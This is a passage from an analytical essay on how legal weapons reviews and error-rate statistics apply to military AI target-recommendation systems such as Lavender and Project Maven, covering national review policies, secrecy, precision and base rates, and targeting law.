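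The policy gives each system an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official responsible for it at its current stage of life. That officer must document and accept the system's risks and limitations, and communicate them before handing responsibility to a successor. The system must perform reliably in well-defined uses, and its controls must include testing and reviews after incidents. An Australian program like Lavender would therefore have a named official responsible for its known weaknesses, which the older European procedures do not expressly require.

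The paragraph on Article 36, under the heading "AI in weapon systems", is narrower. It tells personnel to seek legal advice as early as possible when they study, develop, acquire or adopt AI "in a weapon system". The lawyers then determine whether a review is necessary and at what stage. A project officer who reads the paragraph literally could conclude that they don't need to seek legal advice about software for analysts, because it is not in a weapon system.

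By contrast, an older Australian Department of Defence instruction, disclosed under freedom of information law, requires personnel to involve the department's lawyers in any decision about new or materially modified "weapons, means and methods of warfare", including at every formal decision gate. It also prohibits introducing such items into service without a legal review. The 2026 policy also acknowledges that Article 36 covers means and methods. A careful Australian lawyer would probably send a target recommendation system for review, since the system is likely to be a means of warfare and its regular use a method. But the project officer may never ask the lawyer. Australia could address this risk by requiring personnel to seek legal advice on any AI that helps to select or assess targets.

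### The American directive under revision

In the United States, each service's uniformed lawyers do most of the weapons review work. The country's best-known policy on military AI, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is separate from these reviews but has a similar limit. It governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems", including armed platforms that people operate. Because it includes semi-autonomous functions, it covers more than machines that choose their own targets. It could cover software inside an armed drone that highlights vehicles for the operator, but similar software that marks vehicles for analysts at headquarters would be much harder to include.

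The directive would be useful for recommendation systems if it applied to them. It requires designs, training and doctrine that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (West 2024, *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*). US officials distinguish judgment from control. An officer has complete control over a strike if it can't happen without their click, but can still exercise poor judgment because the screen shows little except a name and a score.

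The directive is being revised. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until early September, to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and urged the department to tighten its definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

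CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing that the military should treat the software-driven kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new regulatory definition. This implies that the existing definition does not cover the chain. If the Pentagon also adopted the new definition for legal reviews, its lawyers would have to examine the whole chain, including the software that recommends targets. Changing Directive 3000.09 alone might not be enough, because the services have their own definitions of the weapons they must review.

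Congressional oversight has similar limits. Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* covers notifying Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements. If the directive does not cover a headquarters targeting tool, the Pentagon does not need to waive it for that tool and so has no waiver to report.

The government's own lawyers have become more important as the Pentagon has tried to remove suppliers' restrictions on the use of their AI models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a new policy requires vendors to let the department deploy their models for "any lawful use". Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures against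 the company. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), US forces in the Iran campaign reportedly used Maven with Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose language model, to identify priority targets and help select munitions.

Under an "any lawful use" contract, the department decides which uses are lawful. There is a good argument for this, since elected governments, unlike software companies, are accountable for wars. But the argument depends on someone in the government examining whether the uses are lawful before the software enters service, and the US rule on weapons reviews does not clearly require that for a language model inside a targeting platform.

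### What secrecy conceals

Even when a government reviews a target recommendation system, the public may learn little about the review. The Dutch ministry gives employees access to reviews only if they need to know the contents. Belgium does not classify its review documents but restricts access in the same way. Germany decides on access case by case. New Zealand and Sweden are more open, at least in principle. People can request official information in New Zealand, and in Sweden they can request the delegation's decisions and any unclassified documents.

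The Netherlands defends its restrictions because reviews contain operational information and manufacturers' proprietary data. Protecting operational information is a strong reason in the case of target recommendation systems. If an armed group learned that a program gave great weight to frequent phone changes, its members could keep their phones or give suspicious-looking ones to other people. A review that listed the conditions in which image recognition performed badly would help an enemy hide its vehicles. Manufacturers may also share less test data with reviewers if they expect competitors to read it.

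These reasons justify withholding the details of a review better than they justify concealing its existence. Without basic information, outsiders cannot distinguish a government that reviewed its software and imposed strict conditions from one whose lawyers decided that the software was not a means of warfare. They also cannot tell whether the reviewers saw independent test results or only the supplier's figures. Published outcomes may also omit some doubtful weapons. For example, when Dutch reviewers warn a service early and it withdraws its request, the case may never appear as a rejection.

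Secrecy also makes it harder to develop the law. Lawyers looking for a customary duty to review weapons must rely on what states publicly do and say. A government that reviews every targeting program in secret adds little to that evidence, and other governments cannot learn from its methods. In a briefing for informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, Human Rights Watch called for a process to develop common good practices on legal reviews, testing and auditing. It also asked states to be immediately transparent about the role of AI in their use of force.

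Existing political commitments set a lower standard. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States developed and 54 states had endorsed by September 2024, is not binding. Under one of its measures, as West quotes it, states should develop military AI with methods, data sources and documentation that are transparent to and auditable by "their relevant defense personnel". That would help a military lawyer who needed to see how a company had trained a targeting program, but it does not commit states to show anything to a legislator or to a family whose house the program had recommended as a target.

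Governments could disclose more without giving an enemy much help. They could state whether they treat target recommendation software as a means or method of warfare, and whether they reviewed a particular system before it entered service. They could also confirm that the reviewers had received independent test data, while keeping the data secret.

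## What does an error rate say about a list of targets?

A reviewer who did receive test data on a target recommendation system might first see a single figure, such as "90% accurate". This could mean that the system finds 90% of the fighters in a city, that it classifies 90% of all residents correctly, or that 90% of the people on its list are fighters. A system can do the first two and still list mostly civilians.

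### The basic measures

When a system decides whether to list someone as a fighter, there are four possible outcomes:

| | System lists the person | System does not list the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Fighter** | True positive | False negative |
| **Civilian** | False positive | True negative |

Engineers combine these outcomes into several rates, of which three matter most here:

- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ all fighters
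- False-positive rate = false positives ÷ all civilians
- Precision = true positives ÷ everyone on the list

The false-positive rate is the share of the city's civilians who are wrongly put on the list. People often confuse it with the share of names on the list that are wrong, which divides the same mistakes by the number of names. An officer deciding whether to approve a name needs to know the precision, which is the share of listed names that are correct.

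In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters. A system with a sensitivity of 90% lists 27,000 of the fighters and misses 3,000. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it also lists 97,000 of the 970,000 civilians. Its precision is 27,000 ÷ 124,000, or about 22%. Nearly four out of five people on the list are civilians, even though the system classified 90% of the city correctly.

This happens because the base rate, the share of fighters in the population, is low. Civilians outnumber fighters by about 32 to 1, so a small fraction of the civilians can be more people than a large fraction of the fighters. Overall accuracy is nearly useless in such a population, because a system that listed nobody would classify 97% of the city correctly.

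A false-positive rate of 1% would reduce the wrong names to 9,700 and raise precision to about 74%. For a precision of 90%, the system could list only 3,000 civilians, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate:

precision = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The same software can have very different precision, meaning the share of the people it flags who are fighters, in different places. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, its precision would be about 99% at a front-line position where half the people are fighters. In a city of a million adults with 3,000 fighters, it would be about 21%. A reviewer who approved the software based on tests at the front would know little about its precision in the city.

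### Moving the threshold

An armed force can change these rates by moving the threshold, the score above which a person goes on the list. The table shows what might happen at three thresholds in the invented city. The strict threshold puts 60% of fighters and 0.1% of civilians on the list, the middle one 90% and 1%, and the loose one 97% and 5%.

| Threshold | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Length of list | Precision |
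|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18,000 | 970 | 18,970 | 95% |
| Middle | 27,000 | 9,700 | 36,700 | 74% |
| Loose | 29,100 | 48,500 | 77,600 | 38% |

Lowering the threshold can lengthen the list but never shorten it, and it usually worsens precision because the system adds people who look less and less like known fighters. Precision can sometimes improve, however. For example, if police officers received the highest scores because they phone fighters every day, a slightly lower threshold might add more fighters than civilians.

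The people a lower threshold adds are typically much less likely to be fighters than the average person on the whole list. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 40,900 people, of whom 2,100, or about 5%, are fighters. An officer who knew only that 38% of the whole list were fighters would greatly overestimate the chance that one of the added people was a fighter.

The choice of threshold depends on how the armed force will use the list. The strict threshold misses 12,000 fighters, so a loose one may be reasonable if analysts use the list only to decide whom to investigate. The loose threshold is much harder to defend if officers attack people on the list with little further investigation.

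Lavender's operators reportedly moved the threshold. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said superiors constantly demanded more targets and that on days without enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but B. said the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative.

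A change of definition can be harder to notice than a change of threshold. If the military starts counting police officers as operatives, the list grows, but its measured precision may not fall, because a checker using the new definition will mark the officers as correct.

### What was 90% of Lavender's list?

About two weeks into the war, according to +972's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that the system was 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then authorized officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

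The Israeli military disputes this account. It told +972 that such systems are "auxiliary tools that assist officers", that an analyst must independently verify each target, and that no such kill list exists. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defense think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the military's systems. But the account is specific enough to show what a reviewer would have to ask about such a figure.

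The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, so the 90% is an estimate of precision. Treating it as a false-positive rate of 10% in the invented example would lead to the wrong conclusion that most of the people on Lavender's list were civilians. If the figure was right and applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 33,300 were correctly identified and 3,700 were not. Lavender analyzed data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 mistakes would imply a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. The rate would be higher if the system in effect considered only adult men, but it would still be low for software that infers membership of a secret organization from people's phones and contacts. Such a low rate is a reason to look closely at how the staff decided which identifications were correct.

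The first difficulty is what "affiliation" means. +972 reports that the sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, but later treats the remaining 10% as people who were not members of Hamas's military wing. Affiliation is broader than membership of the military wing, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians. Suppose checkers found that 270 people in a sample of 300 were affiliated with Hamas, but that 40 of the 270 worked for the police or civil defense and were not in the military wing. The system would be 90% precise for affiliation but only 77% precise for membership of the military wing. The rule of distinction does not permit an attack on a civil defense worker merely because the government that employs him also has a military wing.

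The checkers could also be mistaken. If they looked at the same intercepted calls as the software, they might have been misled by the same evidence. Suppose that 20% of the people on a list are civilians, and that the checkers recognize all the fighters but mistake half of the civilians for fighters. They will report that the list is 90% correct when the true figure is 80%.

Even perfect checkers would be left with sampling error. +972 does not give the exact size of the sample, but if it contained 300 people and 30 were wrong, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

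1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

The error rate would be 10%, plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points. On a list of 37,000 people, that means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. Tripling the sample to 900 would only reduce the margin to about 2 points.

A sample of this size gives a rough estimate of the average error rate but little information about particular groups. One of +972's sources said Lavender marked some minors. If 15 of 300 sampled people were teenagers and the checkers found no mistakes among them, the true error rate for teenagers could still be as high as about 18%.

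The calculation also assumes that the sample came from the list that officers later used. If the military sampled people above one threshold and then lowered the threshold, the sample included none of the people added. The 90% figure would then leave out the names most likely to be wrong.

### When nobody knows the right answer

To calculate any of these rates, a tester needs ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of what each person or object is. The tester can confirm that a photograph from a training range shows a tank by going to look at it, but has no comparable way to establish whether a man in a city at war secretly belongs to an armed group.

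The problem begins before testing, when the system is trained. In a question-and-answer document on Israel's digital tools, Human Rights Watch examined a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The presentation described a tool that Human Rights Watch believes to be Lavender or a related system. The tool uses positive-unlabeled learning, which means engineers train it on data about some people they have labeled as militants and a much larger number they have not labeled.

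The unlabeled people include both civilians and undiscovered militants, so when the system gives one of them a high score, the training data cannot show whether it has made a mistake or correctly identified a militant. Statisticians can still estimate the error rate if they assume that the known militants are typical of the unknown ones. But an armed force may know mostly about commanders, or about members who are careless with their phones, and junior fighters may behave differently. B. told +972 that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, although they made up most of the people Lavender marked.

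The labels may also be wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defense workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The software would then treat their communication patterns as signs of militancy. If testers used the same labels, they would count the resulting recommendations as successes.

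Investigators can sometimes establish the truth after a strike, but their findings may still be disputed. The US military rejected the claim of Barakat, who lost an arm in the 2019 strike in Syria, and according to Shabibi, the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. An engineer would count the strike as a mistake if they believed Barakat, but not if they used the military's findings as ground truth.

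Casualty statistics cannot fill this gap. Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the results. Alleged strikes increased from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilian deaths increased from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5.

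These figures do not support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they do not show that it made them more dangerous either. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside the government can compare the strikes Maven supported with those it did not.

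### How accurate is Maven?

Testing is easier when the target is a tank, and several accuracy figures for Maven are public. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) gives the best-known figures. In early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate dropped to 30% in snow.

These numbers come from an article Katrina Manson published with Bloomberg in late February 2024, so they are older than they may appear in articles about the war in Iran. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said she visited the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in about 2023 and saw an unclassified demonstration. The corps had been testing Maven since 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces her description of a 2020 exercise in which the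 software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and soldiers confirmed the choice. According to *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, the corps's exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

The 60% figure seems to be a sensitivity, the share of real tanks that Maven recognized. If so, it doesn't measure how often Maven mistook a bus for a tank. Listing a bus as a target endangers its passengers, whereas missing a tank is mainly a problem for the attacking force. Software that found only 60% of tanks but never listed a bus would be safer for civilians than software that found 95% of tanks and listed a bus every hour.

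Other published figures measure different things:

| Setting | Reported result | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | About 80% correct after a week | Recognition of people, vehicles and buildings |
| Somalia, soon after December 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Precision, below 50% |
| 18th Airborne Corps, published 2024 | 60%, or 30% in snow | Sensitivity for tanks |
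| Afghanistan and the Philippines | 70% and 30% | "Success rate", undefined |
| Ukraine, long after deployment began | Ten wrong detections per square kilometer | False positives by area |

The first figure comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* and the second from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. The figures could both be true, although they look contradictory. If 80% was a sensitivity, the software could have recognized most of the vehicles in a video while also marking even more rocks and shadows as vehicles.

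The last two rows come from *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the same book. Ten wrong detections per square kilometer would be a very high rate if officers treated each one as a target. If a square kilometer contained one real tank and Maven found it, the precision of the raw detections would be 1 in 11, or about 9%. But Kraus reports that on the record day the Americans passed Ukraine 267 potential targets, far fewer than that rate would produce over a large area. People or other software must have discarded most of the false detections, so the precision of what Ukraine received was probably much higher than 9%.

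Maven has improved since these early versions, and it does some tasks much faster than a human. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. A loose threshold makes sense for this task, because mistaking a bush for a shepherd only delays the strike.

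But the public has no comparable figure for the version that US forces used in Iran. In the March podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that an informed debate would require concrete examples of where the algorithms are and are not reliable. The number of people at risk depends heavily on how reliable they are. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A 1% misidentification rate would have meant about 10 mistaken strikes that day, and a 10% rate about 100. The actual rate cannot be inferred from the tank tests, since many of the targets may have been fixed sites that analysts already knew.

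### Places and people unlike the training data

Much of the variation in Maven's results comes from differences between the images engineers used to train it and those it later had to interpret. The models that did well in Afghanistan had learned to find people against dusty yellow ground, and they did badly when people in the Philippines walked in front of green jungle. In Ukraine, the software performed badly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. According to Manson, the algorithms began to find targets after the Americans collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks outside Kyiv.

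An accuracy figure therefore describes a particular version of the software in particular conditions. When software identifies vehicles, engineers can often see that conditions have changed, because snow, for example, is visible in the image. Changes in people's behavior may be harder to notice. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 described a "target machine" much like Lavender and gave frequent changes of phone or address as examples of suspicious features. Nobody outside the military knows whether Lavender uses these features. If it does, they may have been useful before the war, but bombing and evacuation orders force civilians to move, and one of +972's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. The software could then give thousands of people higher scores because they had fled their homes.

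A system may also misidentify some civilians much more often than others. +972's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defense workers, relatives of militants, and people with the same name and nickname as a militant. Just Security warns more generally that biased training data can cause systems to misclassify civilians by gender, age, race or religion.

An average can hide this. Suppose that 20,000 of the 970,000 civilians in the invented city are police officers or relatives of fighters, and that the system wrongly lists 20% of them but only 0.6% of everyone else. It will list 4,000 people from the small group and 5,700 from the rest. The overall false-positive rate is still 1%, but the small group, about 2% of civilians, accounts for 41% of the mistakes.

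### Mistakes with a common cause

Mistakes often have a common cause, such as a bad label in the training data or an outdated file that matches phone numbers to people, so the number of wrong names can vary widely from list to list. If mistakes were independent, a system with a 10% error rate would usually put between about 80 and 120 wrong names on a list of 1,000. When mistakes share a cause, the same system might put 20 wrong names on one day's list and 400 on another's, while its long-run average remained 10%.

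A random sample from a list can give a good estimate of the list's precision, even if the mistakes on the list share a cause. The estimate is a poor guide to next week's list if the cause appears or disappears by then. Testers would need to repeat the check on new lists and look for patterns among the errors as well as count them.

Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence when their errors share a cause. If two sources each wrongly implicate 10% of civilians and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of civilians will be wrongly implicated by both. But if a militant gives his old phone to his brother, the call records, the location data and the software's score may all point to the brother. An analyst would see three pieces of evidence that agree, although all three depend on the same mistaken belief about who has the phone. B. told +972 that most of Lavender's mistakes arose this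 way, when a target had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger.

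## Does the law set an error rate that a reviewer could apply?

The law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate for target recommendations, and no specific ban covers recommendation software. A reviewer who learns that 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong must therefore work out from the general rules whether that is too many.

### Weapons too inaccurate to be lawful

The general rule most relevant to accuracy is in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which bans indiscriminate attacks, including those using weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Just Security's *The Prohibition on Indiscriminate Attacks* notes that the United States is not a party to the Protocol but regards this ban as customary law.

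A weapon has to be very inaccurate before it is unlawful in itself. The ICRC's commentary gives the example of one "so imprecise that it would inevitably cause indiscriminate damage". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered such a weapon, the unguided Orkan rocket. Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, was charged with ordering the shelling of Zagreb with Orkans in May 1995, according to the ICRC's casebook. The trial judges found in 2007 that an Orkan fired from its maximum range could land about a kilometer from its aim point, and so could not hit a specific target.

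The same tribunal had less success with a numerical standard. In the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the judges treated shells that fell more than 200 meters from a lawful target as evidence of an unlawful attack. In Gotovina's appeal, which the ICRC also reproduces, the appeal judges rejected this standard in 2012 because the trial judges had not linked the figure to the evidence.

Recommendation software can endanger civilians even if every bomb lands where the crew aimed it. Wolf argues that an extremely high rate of wrong recommendations may make attacks indiscriminate if human operators do not correct them. The relevant figure is therefore the team error rate, the share of targets approved by human and machine together that are wrong. Wolf does not specify a threshold, but the rule excludes only the worst systems. Attacking everyone on a list that consists mostly of civilians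 would surely be indiscriminate, but if nine out of ten approved targets are correct, it is hard to argue that the system "inevitably" causes indiscriminate damage.

### How much doubt is too much?

Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers to consider a person a civilian "in case of doubt". Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally have a civilian purpose. A machine-learning system's score is only a probability, so Article 50, read literally, would forbid an attack on anyone the system recommended unless other evidence removed all doubt.

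States have never applied the rule so strictly. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, explain that attackers may accept some doubt but may not act on mere speculation, and that states have not agreed on a line between the two. The diplomats who drafted the Protocol in the 1970s rejected two proposals for one. Australia proposed presuming that a person was a civilian until his status was "otherwise established", and Belgium and Britain proposed presuming it until there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act.

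Later official and expert texts describe the required certainty in words. Schmitt and Schauss collect several of them:

| Source | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK military manual | Only "substantial doubt" requires treating someone as a civilian | The UK's reading of the Protocol |
| US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military one | Rules of engagement |
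| US counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, 2013 | "Near certainty" about the target, and that no non-combatants will be hurt | Presidential policy |
| Harvard manual on air and missile warfare | Doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back | Experts' restatement of the law |

A reviewer cannot confidently convert any of these into a percentage. "Near certainty" presumably rules out a one-in-ten chance that the target is a civilian, but "reasonable certainty" might not.

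A government can abandon the strictest standard in the table without changing the law. In a speech to American generals and admirals, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked what he called "stupid rules of engagement" (Just Security, *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*). Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that he has also replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm. If a reviewer approves a system assuming that commanders will need near certainty before they strike, the approval is no longer sound once that requirement is dropped.

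In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual, which had previously denied that any presumption of civilian status existed. The manual now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. In *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023), West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts criticize the change for going further than Additional Protocol I, which they say protects people in cases of doubt but does not require soldiers to begin by presuming that everyone is a civilian. A high score from a recommendation system is information that indicates a military objective, but the passage does not specify how reliable such information has to be.

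All these standards apply to one target at a time. An officer might reasonably decide that a 90% chance that a person is a fighter is enough to attack. If officers make the same decision about 1,000 people, they should expect to attack about 100 civilians, although no single decision looked reckless. A weapons reviewer can estimate that total in advance, but the doubt rule gives no way to judge it.

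### A sliding scale

Schmitt and Schauss reject the idea of a fixed threshold. In their view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They express the condition for a lawful attack as:

V<sub>DE</sub> × P<sub>DE</sub> > V<sub>UH</sub> × P<sub>UH</sub>

V<sub>DE</sub> is the value of the effect the attacker wants, and P<sub>DE</sub> is the probability of achieving it. V<sub>UH</sub> is the weight given to civilian harm if the target is misidentified, and P<sub>UH</sub> is the probability of that harm. Both probabilities depend on whether the identification is right and whether the attack kills the person it hits. P<sub>DE</sub> also depends on whether the death would have the desired effect, since a capable deputy may replace a commander who is killed.

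The formula becomes simpler if the attack is equally likely to kill a fighter or a civilian, and if killing the right person would certainly have the desired effect. Where *p* is the probability that the identification is right, the attack is lawful if:

*p* > V<sub>UH</sub> ÷ (V<sub>DE</sub> + V<sub>UH</sub>)

Suppose the unintended harm has a weight of 4. If killing a junior fighter is worth 1, the attacker must be more than 80% sure of the identification. If killing a senior commander is worth 16, the attacker need only be more than 20% sure. A list that is 74% correct would then be good enough for attacks on commanders but not for attacks on junior fighters.

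Schmitt and Schauss stress that nobody can measure these values and that the formula is only an aid to thinking. But at the 20% figure, four out of five such attacks would hit a civilian whom the attacker had mistaken for a commander, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that protects people in case of doubt. Adil Haque, a legal scholar whose work they discuss, avoids this result by requiring in every case that the evidence clearly favor the conclusion that the person is a lawful target. Above that minimum, Haque lets the required certainty depend on the target's importance. A reasonable belief might justify an attack on an insurgent leader, while an attack on a member with minor administrative duties might require near certainty.

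Haque's minimum makes the sliding scale more plausible, and a reviewer could use the two together. The reviewer could approve a system for senior commanders, rather than for "members of armed groups", and demand further evidence before any attack on a junior member. That would matter for a system like Lavender, because most of the people it marked were reportedly junior operatives.

### Verification and the reasonable commander

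Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its humanitarian benefits outweigh its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. The first possible precaution is to measure how often the system is wrong, because nobody can estimate the benefit of the others without knowing that.

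Suppose engineers could halve a system's errors by making it slower. The change would prevent 100 mistakes per 1,000 recommendations if two in ten were wrong, but only five if one in 100 were wrong. On Wolf's reading, the law might require the slower version in the first case but not in the second. The duty to verify therefore gives an armed force less reason to reduce errors as they become rarer, but it sets no error rate at which that reason ends.

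Commanders do not break the law merely because a target turns out to be a civilian. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, explains in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025) that commanders must make reasonable, good-faith assessments based on the information they have or reasonably should have. According to ICRC guidance quoted by Schmitt and Schauss, the required certainty also depends on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. Staff planning to bomb a suspect's home next week usually have time to look for more evidence, so they have less excuse for acting on the same doubt than a patrol under fire, which may have seconds to decide.

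The words "reasonably should have" make the weapons review relevant to later attacks. If a review found that half of a system's recommendations in one district were wrong, a commander there could hardly claim to have acted reasonably on a recommendation alone. An armed force could not safely avoid this problem by declining to measure the errors. Wolf quotes a committee that told the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. An armed force that did not know how often its main source of targets was wrong would struggle to show that it had such a system.

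### Where errors enter

Wolf argues that the duty to take feasible precautions covers all three stages of verification: legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Careful work at one stage does not make up for an error at another. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building, an error that even careful legal analysis of the intended target would not have prevented.

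Legal qualification means deciding which kinds of people or objects the military may attack. Humans probably made this decision for Lavender. An error here affects everyone in the category, and testing the software will not reveal it. States and experts disagree about what counts as an error. The ICRC holds that only members of an armed group with a continuous combat function lose their protection as civilians, while Schmitt, Schauss and many governments think any member may be attacked. If 70% of the people on a list fight for an armed group and another 20% only cook or keep accounts for it, the list is 90% correct on the broader view and 70% correct on the ICRC's.

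Classification is deciding whether a particular person belongs to the category. Software could in principle look for the conduct that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. More often it relies on proxies, which are features that tend to accompany membership. A uniform is a very good proxy in a war between regular armies, while being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant is a poor one, though it may become useful when combined with many others. Errors can arise because the proxies are weak, the threshold is too low, or the program malfunctions.

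A human check may catch some of these errors, especially if it uses information the software did not use. Lavender's operators reportedly checked whether the person was male. That check would catch women the system had marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a male civilian from a male fighter.

Identification and location mean finding the person whom the military has classified as a target. A phone is a proxy here too, and someone else may be carrying it. If 90% of the names on a list are correct, the military finds the right person 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, only about 86% of strikes will be aimed at a fighter the military meant to attack. A reviewer who saw only the 90% figure would underestimate the risk, and might not learn of the 95% figure if a separate program tracked the phones.

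### The comparison with bombs

The best argument that existing reviews can handle these systems is that reviewers have long dealt with weapons that fail at a known rate. Every type of bomb sometimes misses its aim point, and some bombs do not explode. Reviewers do not condemn a weapon for either reason alone. They consider how often these failures happen and restrict the weapon's use where necessary.

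The usual measure of a bomb's accuracy is its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the bombs land. If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern in all directions, the share that land farther away than a distance *r* is:

0.5<sup>(*r* ÷ CEP)²</sup>

About 6% of bombs with a CEP of 10 meters land more than 20 meters from the aim point, and 0.2% land more than 30 meters away. A reviewer can use such figures and the blast radius to restrict the bomb's use near houses.

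A dud rate is the share of munitions that fail to explode as intended. If a barrage scatters 10,000 bomblets with a dud rate of 5%, about 500 remain on the ground, where a farmer or a child may set them off years later. Governments have sometimes set numerical limits on such failures. Under the Amended Mines Protocol of 1996, no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as mines after 120 days. In 2008 the Pentagon adopted a policy to give up, by the end of 2018, cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, but it dropped the deadline in 2017.

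These precedents show that lawyers can work with probabilities and that states can agree on a number. They are most useful for software that recognizes military equipment. Trumbull imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99% of armored vehicles but mistakes one in ten school buses for one. If it encountered 20 armored vehicles and 50 school buses, it would attack about 20 armored vehicles and five buses, so one attack in five would hit a bus. Trumbull suggests flying the drone at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are parked. Trumbull's drone is an autonomous weapon, but a reviewer could attach similar conditions to software that only recommends vehicles as targets.

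The comparison is much weaker when the error concerns a person's legal status. Testers can measure the distance between a crater and an aim point, but they may never learn whether someone killed in a strike belonged to an armed group. A commander who knows a bomb's CEP can also see which houses are at risk and choose a smaller bomb, but knowing that a list of names is 90% correct does not help the commander identify which people on it are civilians.

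The legal consequences also differ. When a bomb misses a barracks and hits the house next door, the attacker was aiming at a lawful target, and the proportionality rule governs the expected harm to the neighbors. When the software marks a civilian as a fighter, the attacker aims at the civilian, and a more accurate weapon is more likely to hit that person. During the war in Afghanistan, American aircraft twice attacked Red Cross warehouses by mistake, and the bombs landed where the crews had aimed them.

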